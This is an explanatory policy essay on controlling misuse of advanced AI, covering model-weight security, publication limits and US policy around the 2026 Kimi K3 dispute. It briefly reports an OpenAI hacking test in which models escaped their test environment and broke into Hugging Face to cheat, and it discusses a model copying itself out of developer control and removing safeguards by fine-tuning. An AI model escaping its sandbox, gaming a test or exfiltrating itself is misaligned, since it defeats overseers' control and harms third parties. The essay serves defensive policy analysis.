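# Model weights, compute or the people in control: where to act against the misuse of advanced AI

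## What can be controlled, and who the wrong hands might be

Misuse of advanced AI is the deliberate use of a highly capable AI system to do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, repressing a population or seizing power. People who worry about it disagree on where to intervene. Some would guard the trained model. Others would restrict access to the specialised chips needed to build and run one, or regulate the companies and officials who decide how it is used. Some people doubt that these are the right choices, either because they suspect that the most dangerous people already control the systems, or because they expect the technology to spread whatever governments do and would rather prepare society for it.

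### The dispute of July 2026

Most of these positions were argued in one public dispute in the second half of July 2026. On 16 July Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled its Kimi K3 model and promised to release it by 27 July for anyone to download and run. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 trailed the two strongest American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but claimed that it beat the other models it had tested. Early outside results roughly agreed. In blind comparisons on the rating site Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for one kind of programming, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), which also warned that benchmarks only hours old may overstate a model's ability. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall,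 as Uren noted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

The US government reacted within about a week. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale by training on their answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the options included sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would cut a company off from American suppliers and customers unless they obtained a licence. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The officials were targeting China more than open models. A speaker in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion said that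 nobody in Washington was pushing to ban freely downloadable models as such, and that most Chinese models happened to be freely downloadable.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and use targeted legal measures against unlawful copying. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend. By 3 August, the list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, but not Anthropic's.

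Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3 as promised. In a post for Anthropic, he denied ever wanting a ban on open models and argued that banning American businesses from using them would miss the people he feared, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead asked for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release.

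Everyone in this dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* pointed out that freely available models spread demand for them well beyond a handful of big developers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else can run, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their rivals, in a post quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). OpenAI's position is harder to determine, since it signed the letter but, according to the New York Times, had also pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors.

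Moonshot had its own reasons to let others host its model. Three days after the launch, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* described letting others host the model as practical. The licence also brings some of that business back to Moonshot, because hosting companies with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months must first reach a separate agreement with it (Willison, 2026). Each party's requests also suited that party, so they are weak evidence about what would reduce misuse. The parties' concessions, a few of which are discussed below, are stronger evidence.

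The threatened blacklisting had not happened by mid-October (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The American government instead restricted access to computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). On 16 October, Beijing had proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI technology (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

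### How a model is made and used

Everyone was arguing over a very large file of numbers, called weights, which together encode everything the model can do. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Before training, they are more or less random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word or word fragment (a token), measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. This first stage, pretraining, builds the model's basic abilities and takes a great deal of computation. In the second stage, post-training, the developer works on particular skills and on the model's conduct, including teaching it to refuse certain requests.

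In AI, "compute" means both the chips and data centres that do this work and the amount of calculation they perform. People measure that amount in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and compare training runs by the total each one took.

Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. K3 is divided into specialised blocks, and only a few of them work on each token, so 104 billion weights are active at any one step, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per active weight, that comes to roughly 200 billion FLOP per token, which a modern AI chip can perform in a fraction of a second. But the whole model is so large that Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more such chips to serve it efficiently. The file is a 1.56-terabyte download that would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Copying a model is therefore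 far easier than running it well, and much of the later argument about theft and about chips depends on that difference.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A hospital might use it to teach a model how the hospital keeps records, while someone else might use it to remove the model's refusals. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on a downloadable model are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

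Distillation can copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer puts a large number of questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and the signatories of the July letter defended it as a common and legitimate technique. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

A closed model's weights stay with the developer. Every customer request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can refuse it, keep a record of it or suspend the account behind it. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and modify. ("Open source" strictly means that the source code is public, and Moonshot avoids the term for K3.) In July, the letter's signatories accepted that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions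 are hard to trace. Amodei, on the other side of the debate, likewise wrote that nobody can withdraw released weights.

Companies also run open models as services. On the day of publication, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. These companies can refuse a customer, but the customer can then download the model's weights and rent chips elsewhere.

A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Moonshot itself said K3 fell slightly short of that, but the model alarmed people because it came so close and its weights were free to download.

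### Six routes to a dangerous capability

Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors, by any means. There are six routes by which a capability can reach someone who would use it to do great harm.

1. Theft of weights. An intruder, or an employee whom somebody has bribed or threatened, copies the file. The thief then has the same model as the developer, though not the hardware to run it, and the developer may not notice.

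2. Publication of weights. The developer puts the file online. Nobody has to break in, and violent groups and hostile governments can download it along with everybody else.

3. Distillation. A rival opens accounts with a closed developer, gathers answers in bulk and trains on them. It still needs chips and skilled staff, though Amodei says that it needs far less computing than it would to train from scratch. How much K3 owes to this is in dispute. Moonshot credits changes to the model's architecture, and Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and so had little reason to flatter a competitor, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

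4. Independent training. A company or a state assembles chips, data and researchers and builds its own model. It need not own the chips. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers providers outside China, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

5. Ordinary use of a developer's service. Somebody signs up and asks for help. Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said that it had banned and reported accounts. It could see the misuse because Claude runs on systems that the company oversees.

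6. Abuse by insiders or owners. The people who run a developer, or a government with power over it, already have the model. The safeguards that customers meet need not apply to them either. In July 2026 OpenAI switched off safeguards on its own models to measure what they could do in a hacking test. That was a legitimate purpose, but it means that less restricted versions exist inside the company and that somebody there decides when to run them.

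One route can also lead to another. Anyone who distils a closed model starts as its customer, and if they then publish the result, anyone can download a capability that was previously behind a guarded service, without a break-in. If Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot is true, Moonshot did this. A thief could publish a stolen model just as easily.

### Four kinds of adversary

Small groups that want to kill or terrorise have little money and are unlikely to build a frontier model themselves. The worry is that someone else's model will give them the expertise they lack, above all in biology. Amodei fears that an attacker could use widely available materials to start a pandemic long before defenders could produce and distribute a countermeasure.

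Criminals want money and will repeat whatever works. They can do a lot of damage with modest means. The US Justice Department ties Scattered Spider, a loose community of mostly young hackers, to over 100 break-ins and more than $100 million in ransom payments. One of the group's main methods was talking company help desks into resetting passwords. Criminals like these can pay for subscriptions and rent chips by the hour, but they couldn't afford a billion-dollar data centre.

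A hostile state can try every route at once, using spies to steal weights and a domestic industry to distil or train models. This is Amodei's main fear, and it has little to do with publishing models. He wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Which states count as hostile depends on who is speaking. Lichtenberg reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) that the day after K3's debut, China's president, Xi Jinping, called on countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which analysts took as a jab at American export controls.

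The last kind of adversary is whoever runs the developer or the state. A company's leadership, a faction within it or a government could turn a model against the public it is supposed to serve, without stealing or smuggling anything. The July letter's warning about leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" is a mild version of this concern. This category overlaps with hostile states, since a government that is hostile to its neighbours may also abuse a model against its own citizens.

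Harm that nobody intended is a separate problem. In the hacking test that OpenAI ran in July, its models, with no human adversary directing them, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to cheat on the test.

The July quarrel was partly about which of these people to fear. Amodei put authoritarian states first and asked for chip controls. The letter's signatories worried about dependence on a few closed companies, so they wanted more models published. The proposal to stop American businesses from using Chinese models would have left violent groups and criminals free to download K3.

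### Which control touches which route

The table matches the main proposals to the routes they could affect if they worked as intended.

| Control | Routes it touches | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Theft; abuse by insiders | On the stored file, and on the staff who can copy it or run it alone |
| Restricting publication | Publication | On the developer's decision to release |
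| Controlling compute | Independent training; distillation; theft and publication in part | On the sale, shipment and rental of chips |
| Checking and monitoring customers | Ordinary use; distillation | On accounts and the requests they send |
| Testing models before release | Publication; ordinary use | On the decision to release, and on the safeguards a service must have |
| Regulating the developer as an organisation | Theft; publication; ordinary use; abuse by insiders | On security, reporting and internal procedures |
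| Limiting the power of those in charge | Abuse by insiders or owners | On who may give a model orders, and who can see what they ordered |
| Preparing society | None | On the damage, once somebody has the capability |

Compute is listed as a control against theft and publication because a stolen or downloaded model still needs chips to run. How useful this control is depends on how many chips the model needs and whether an adversary could rent them. Preparation, such as repairing vulnerable software and stockpiling vaccines, works the same way however an attacker obtained the model, but it does not block any of the ways of obtaining one.

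Testing affects a route to misuse only if somebody can act on a bad result. Amodei wants the tests to be mandatory and thinks they would have to be global, with China taking part. By August 2026 the United States had a looser arrangement, which one person who spoke to Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) called "a pre-release cooperation mechanism". The government was handling limits on Chinese models in a separate negotiation.

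## The case for protecting model weights from theft

A developer that keeps its model closed has one very valuable file to protect, the model's weights. People who would protect the weights first argue that a thief gains more from them than from anything else the developer owns, and that they are also easier to guard. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, makes this case at length, and most later work on the subject uses its vocabulary.

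Training a frontier model takes chips, data and a great deal of expertise, and the weights are the result. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants an equivalent model without copying the weights has to assemble the same ingredients. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's general design, which the weights may reveal, and chips to run it on. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, although it is harder to say how many chips a very large model needs.

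Theft is also permanent, because the thief can make further copies for almost nothing and the developer cannot recall any of them. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

A thief also avoids every safeguard on the developer's service and can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the thief could then distribute the unrestricted version at scale. A violent group unable to break into a data centre might then get the model from someone who had stolen it.

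Model weights are easier to guard than a model's design or training data because they are so large. They run to terabytes, which nobody can memorise or repeat over the phone, as the think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. An engineer can remember a model's design, many engineers need to know it, and much of the training data comes from public sources. Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can keep the weights on a few machines and give few people access. This applies only to closed models. RAND saw no value in guarding copies of a model that anyone can download, so securing weights would not prevent the misuse of an open model such as Kimi K3.

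### Thieves and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for real cases of each method of attack. They listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed login details
- defeating the system that controls access
- going around that system, for example by finding a less protected copy
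- attacks particular to AI systems, which include distillation
- eavesdropping on data or networks
- physical intrusion
- tampering with suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

Intruders have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Defending against one category doesn't protect a developer against the others, since even a perfect firewall doesn't stop a bribed employee.

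The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and infrastructure they can use in one operation. Security levels SL1 to SL5 each describe the protection a developer needs against the attacker class with the same number, and each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
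|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, an insider-threat programme |
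| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Limits on outbound data built into hardware, encryption of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks |

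RAND's definitions are less confident at the higher security levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations it faces. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

The experts also gave similar answers about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but very different ones about spies, physical intrusion and the most capable states. RAND warned that its assessment may understate what states can do, because much of their activity never becomes public. The upper levels therefore rest on the judgement of people who disagreed, without the shared experience that supports the lower levels.

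RAND also assumed that any state trying to steal weights would be foreign and acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect them from its own government, which might use its power against the company. Tighter security could also make matters worse by leaving a powerful model under the control of a very small group.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 security controls for reaching that level, which RAND adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue for information systems in general. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

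If SL3's controls work as RAND expects, a developer could prevent theft by most criminals and violent groups in about a year, which is quick compared with building a data centre or negotiating a treaty. SL3 covers many of the attackers worth worrying about, including employees with a grudge and groups roughly like Scattered Spider, the hackers who talked help desks into resetting passwords. The main uncertainty is whether developers will adopt the controls. In 2024, RAND urged them to cut the number of people with access, gather all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and set up insider-threat programmes. It thought most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year. Its estimate of the time needed has hardly changed since then, and the proposal is still voluntary.

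### How far developers have got

Developers do not say publicly which level they have reached, so outsiders depend on estimates. In a 2025 talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said she thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 prohibits. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with the developers' security staff, so she is better placed to judge than most people. However, she offered the estimate as a personal impression, and she is campaigning for better security.

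A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also put most developers at SL2 to SL3. RAND's 2024 interviews, which included 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, found that developers had not yet fully put its most urgent recommendations into practice. Nobody has published an audit that would settle the matter, and the companies may have improved since Thiergart's estimate in May 2025. The least secure developers matter more than the average, because a thief choosing between two equally capable models will go to the developer with weaker security. SL4 at the other developer then makes little difference to the public.

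The standard for the top level, SL5, is still a first draft. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings, hardware and staff vetting. They don't expect developers to adopt SL5 now, but want it to be available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch to it within six months of deciding to. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

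Under the draft, the developer's most sensitive work happens on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains even more isolated areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building, where the machines that hold the weights run only code that staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if all other protections fail. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights.

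Developers cannot yet put some of these protections in place. Thiergart and colleagues found that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attack. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the best state hackers. If those links cannot be secured, developers might have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

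The second danger covered in the draft is that a model might try to copy itself out of the developer's control. This looks less remote since OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The defences against self-copying overlap considerably with those against states, but the first draft contains none specific to self-copying.

Several groups want governments to do more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards are a poor fit for AI data centres. Monitoring tools that work in an ordinary company may not keep up with the volume of data, and shutting machines down to contain an intrusion wastes expensive computing time. IAPS wants a dedicated standard that starts from current best practice and tightens in stages. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report,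 goes further and proposes a national programme in the United States covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Standards do little unless somebody enforces them, and another RAND study looked at how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce theirs.

### Limits on outbound data

Because the weights are a large file, developers can also slow a thief down by capping the total amount of data that leaves the machines holding them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits this idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt. The cap works even against intruders whose methods nobody foresaw. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they got in.

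K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in 22,400 seconds, or about 6 hours, so an intruder could copy it overnight. At 1 megabit per second, a thousand times slower, the transfer takes about 259 days. The intruder has to stay hidden all that time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the copy is complete.

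Text takes up so little space that a slow connection can still be useful. At about six bytes per word, 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 words every second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. If 100 million people each receive 5,000 words a day, the service sends out about 3 terabytes of text daily, slightly more than the size of the whole model. An intruder who used a tenth of that capacity would have the file in under ten days. Pictures and video would require a much higher cap.

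RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no inconvenience to customers, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right, but about different models. A cap gives strong protection to a model that the developer uses only internally, and much less to one that serves the public. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for internal use, by a developer whose best models are automating its own research.

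Developers can narrow the gap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing what customers receive and lowering the cap on outbound data to match, because text compresses much better than weights do. It also proposes a more ambitious design that keeps the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model queries the strong one, which returns only very short answers, and then writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes another measure, letting a message out only when it answers an incoming request, and reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data.

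The 259-day figure leaves out several factors, the biggest of which is compression. Moonshot distributes K3 as a 1.56-terabyte file, which would take about 144 days to transfer at the same speed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it far more and cut the transfer from months to days. The paper measured the performance of repaired models only for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the figure for a frontier model is uncertain. Still, a developer who calculates a cap from the size of the ordinary file will set it too high.

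The example also applies only to theft over the network, but a thief could carry out the whole file at once on a drive. An insider may have permission to copy the weights, or know of a copy on a machine that the cap does not cover. RAND's higher security levels therefore combine limits on outbound data with guards, searches and restrictions on who may handle the weights.

### Objections and replies

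Security slows research, which may make a developer lose to faster competitors. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart, who wants SL5, concedes much of the objection. She said that dividing staff into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much, that US security clearances take too long, and that the companies depend on large numbers of foreign engineers. She also said that many of their engineers would not agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

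To answer the objection, RAND proposes that researchers run and study a model through software that will not let them copy the weights. The task force proposes preparing the slow parts of SL5 now and accepting the inconvenience only if it becomes necessary. Neither approach has been shown to work at the scale of a frontier developer, and the objection is serious for SL4 and SL5. It is much weaker for SL3, which RAND thinks a company can reach within a year. Developers pay for security while other people bear much of the harm from a theft, which is a reason to expect developers to invest too little in security without regulation or public money.

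A different criticism is that the weights may be the wrong thing to guard. A developer's methods for training and running models can be worth as much to a rival, and some can be explained in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to these secrets, with the help of 20 experts, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They cited an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An important discovery might leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which limits on outbound data can't prevent. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal secrets by accident.

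Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal such secrets and proposed five security levels to match. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The highest could involve travel bans, an end to remote work on the secrets and even living quarters on site. The researchers expect protecting these secrets to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because secrets spread through people, documents and meetings.

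Stolen weights give whoever has them a working model straight away, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these could still sell the method to somebody who has them. A terrorist group would therefore gain little from a new training method but might gain a lot from a finished model. A state with its own AI industry could use either, and might prefer the method because it would improve every model the state trained afterwards. Securing the weights is therefore a better defence against small groups than against a rival state. It is also necessary for keeping the methods secret, since the weights can reveal some of them.

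Some people doubt that a stolen model would stay valuable for long. If rivals keep catching up, as Moonshot nearly did with K3, the thief's advantage may last only months. This is a good argument about commercial competition, and it limits the general case for secrecy. Guarding a closed model also no longer prevents a harm once an open-weight model can do the same harm. RAND itself lists the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere among the factors to consider when choosing a security level.

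Before then, however, a few months may matter a great deal. Somebody who wants to build a biological weapon only needs a model that is good enough, and a stolen model does not become less capable when a better one appears. Defenders would also lose months they could have spent preparing. Separately, Thiergart and colleagues argue that models able to automate AI research could improve their successors quickly, so even a brief lead might grow. In her talk, Thiergart added that security would still matter if China drew level with the United States, because each side would then have more reason to sabotage the other's systems. Both arguments depend on how fast automated research will be, which nobody has measured yet.

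The last doubt is whether anything can keep out a determined state. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers might take around five years of development. In 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described that problem as one of the hardest in AI security. RAND's experts disagreed even on the goal. At the extremes, some thought SL3 was enough against everyone, and others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations.

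If the pessimists are right, securing the weights will not stop the adversary Amodei fears most from stealing a model it wants badly enough, but it could still make the theft take more money and effort. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful at the highest priority. A developer at SL3 is exposed to all of these operations. At SL4, most of the standard ones should fail, and a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, with a budget of up to $1 billion and years of work by specialists it might need elsewhere.

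## The case for restricting which weights are published

Security measures don't stop a developer from publishing its own weights, as Moonshot did with K3. People who favour limits on publication argue that a company should not make this decision alone, because nobody can undo it.

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can retrain the model, add a filter or switch the service off. Once the weights are published, it can only release a better version and hope that people stop using the old one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warn that nobody tracks dangerous capabilities consistently, so people may not learn that a model has crossed a threshold until its weights are public.

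The developer also cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines, which makes the record of misuse hard to interpret. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they did not take this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, since people would notice a catastrophe whichever model had helped to cause it. It is much weaker evidence about smaller crimes, where a model's help might go undetected.

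Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face when it searched for a common label for models altered in this way. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, reported that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, had appeared since its release in 2025. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning that looked harmless weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the change. The counts of altered models show how easily safeguards can be removed, but they do not measure harm, because the danger of a model without safeguards depends on its abilities.

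Anyone judging an open model should therefore assume that its safeguards will be removed. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a developer that holds a model back can still publish it later. That is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, although waiting delays the benefits for everyone who would have used the model well.

### What a limit could look like

Most of the options appear in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

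The bluntest restriction is a ban on publishing certain models, which binds the developer and can keep the weights off the internet. In July 2026, however, the ban under discussion in Washington was mostly a ban on American companies using Chinese models. That would bind only customers who obey the law, and the weights would stay online. The American government can ban American developers from publishing a model, but it can do little about a developer in Beijing beyond banning the use of its models.

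A licensing system would let a developer publish weights only with a government agency's approval, or let only approved organisations hold them. Such a system differs from the licence a developer attaches to its own model, which is a contract and easy to ignore. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

Under staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them only if no serious problem has appeared. The developer can at least partly reverse every step before the last. But a model behind a guarded service may look safer than it will be once people can alter it, so the early stages are informative only if the vetted researchers try to misuse the model. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a tiered version in which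 more capable models face stricter conditions, and the weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

Export controls would require a licence to send weights abroad. They suit a closed model, whose developer knows where the copies are. A public download is available in every country at once, so a control on it either amounts to a ban on publishing or has no effect. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a similar point about chips in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026): chips are scarce and traceable, while software can be copied for almost nothing.

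Mandatory testing before release would cover both open and closed models, but the same model might pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. A hosted model keeps its filters and account checks, while testers have to examine a downloadable model with its refusals removed, because an attacker could remove them. If the tests were legally binding, they would in effect ban publishing the weights of a model that passed only as a service.

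### The marginal-risk test

In its 2024 report, the NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. If people can learn something equally well from a textbook, publishing a model that can explain it adds little risk, however alarming the answer looks. The comparison also includes closed models. A criminal who can get the same help by subscribing to a closed model gains less from downloading an open one, though he does gain privacy.

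Applying the test means naming a particular harm, working out how far an adversary could get without the model, and measuring how much further the adversary gets with it. In 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that no study had yet evaluated how much a model trained on material such as the virology literature would add to the development of biological weapons.

NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring models while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. It found that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions, but said the government should keep the option of imposing them later. Monitoring also has drawbacks. It requires a large investment in government expertise, and its disclosure duties burden small companies more than large ones.

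OpenAI used similar reasoning with gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and released it after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing open or closed models. Petropoulos and colleagues consider this sensible but limited. They object that OpenAI measured the model against a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight.

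The marginal-risk test is a good guide to a single release but a poor one to a series, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers publish ten models, each slightly more capable than the last. Every model may pass when compared with the one before it, even though the tenth would have failed badly against what existed before the first. A fixed threshold, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, would avoid this problem. But it would also forbid a company to publish a model when an equally dangerous one is already online, which would prevent very little harm.

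It also lets the least careful developer set the baseline for everyone else. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have done the tests privately, but the next developer could still point to their models as tools that already existed.

### American policy up to December 2026

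The first American attempt to control weights did not cover open models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide licensing of advanced chips with export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a regulation of 19 November 2026 formally repealed the rule, including its control on weights, and restricted overseas data centres serving Chinese companies.

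Meanwhile, the government had focused mainly on closed models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before sharing them with other partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days and that many companies wanted less.

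On 4 August, officials told the leading American developers how the testing would work. Accounts of the meeting differ on which models would be exempt. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, cited sources who said Chinese open models would be exempt, while Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) described American open models as exempt. Both accounts could be correct if, as Xinhua also reported, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. The government had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and noted that its coverage was unclear.

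So the government was testing models that their developers could withdraw, but exempting open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. It had practical reasons, since a voluntary scheme has little influence over a Chinese company and the White House wanted American open models to succeed. K3 also trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. That last reason applies only as long as the gap remains.

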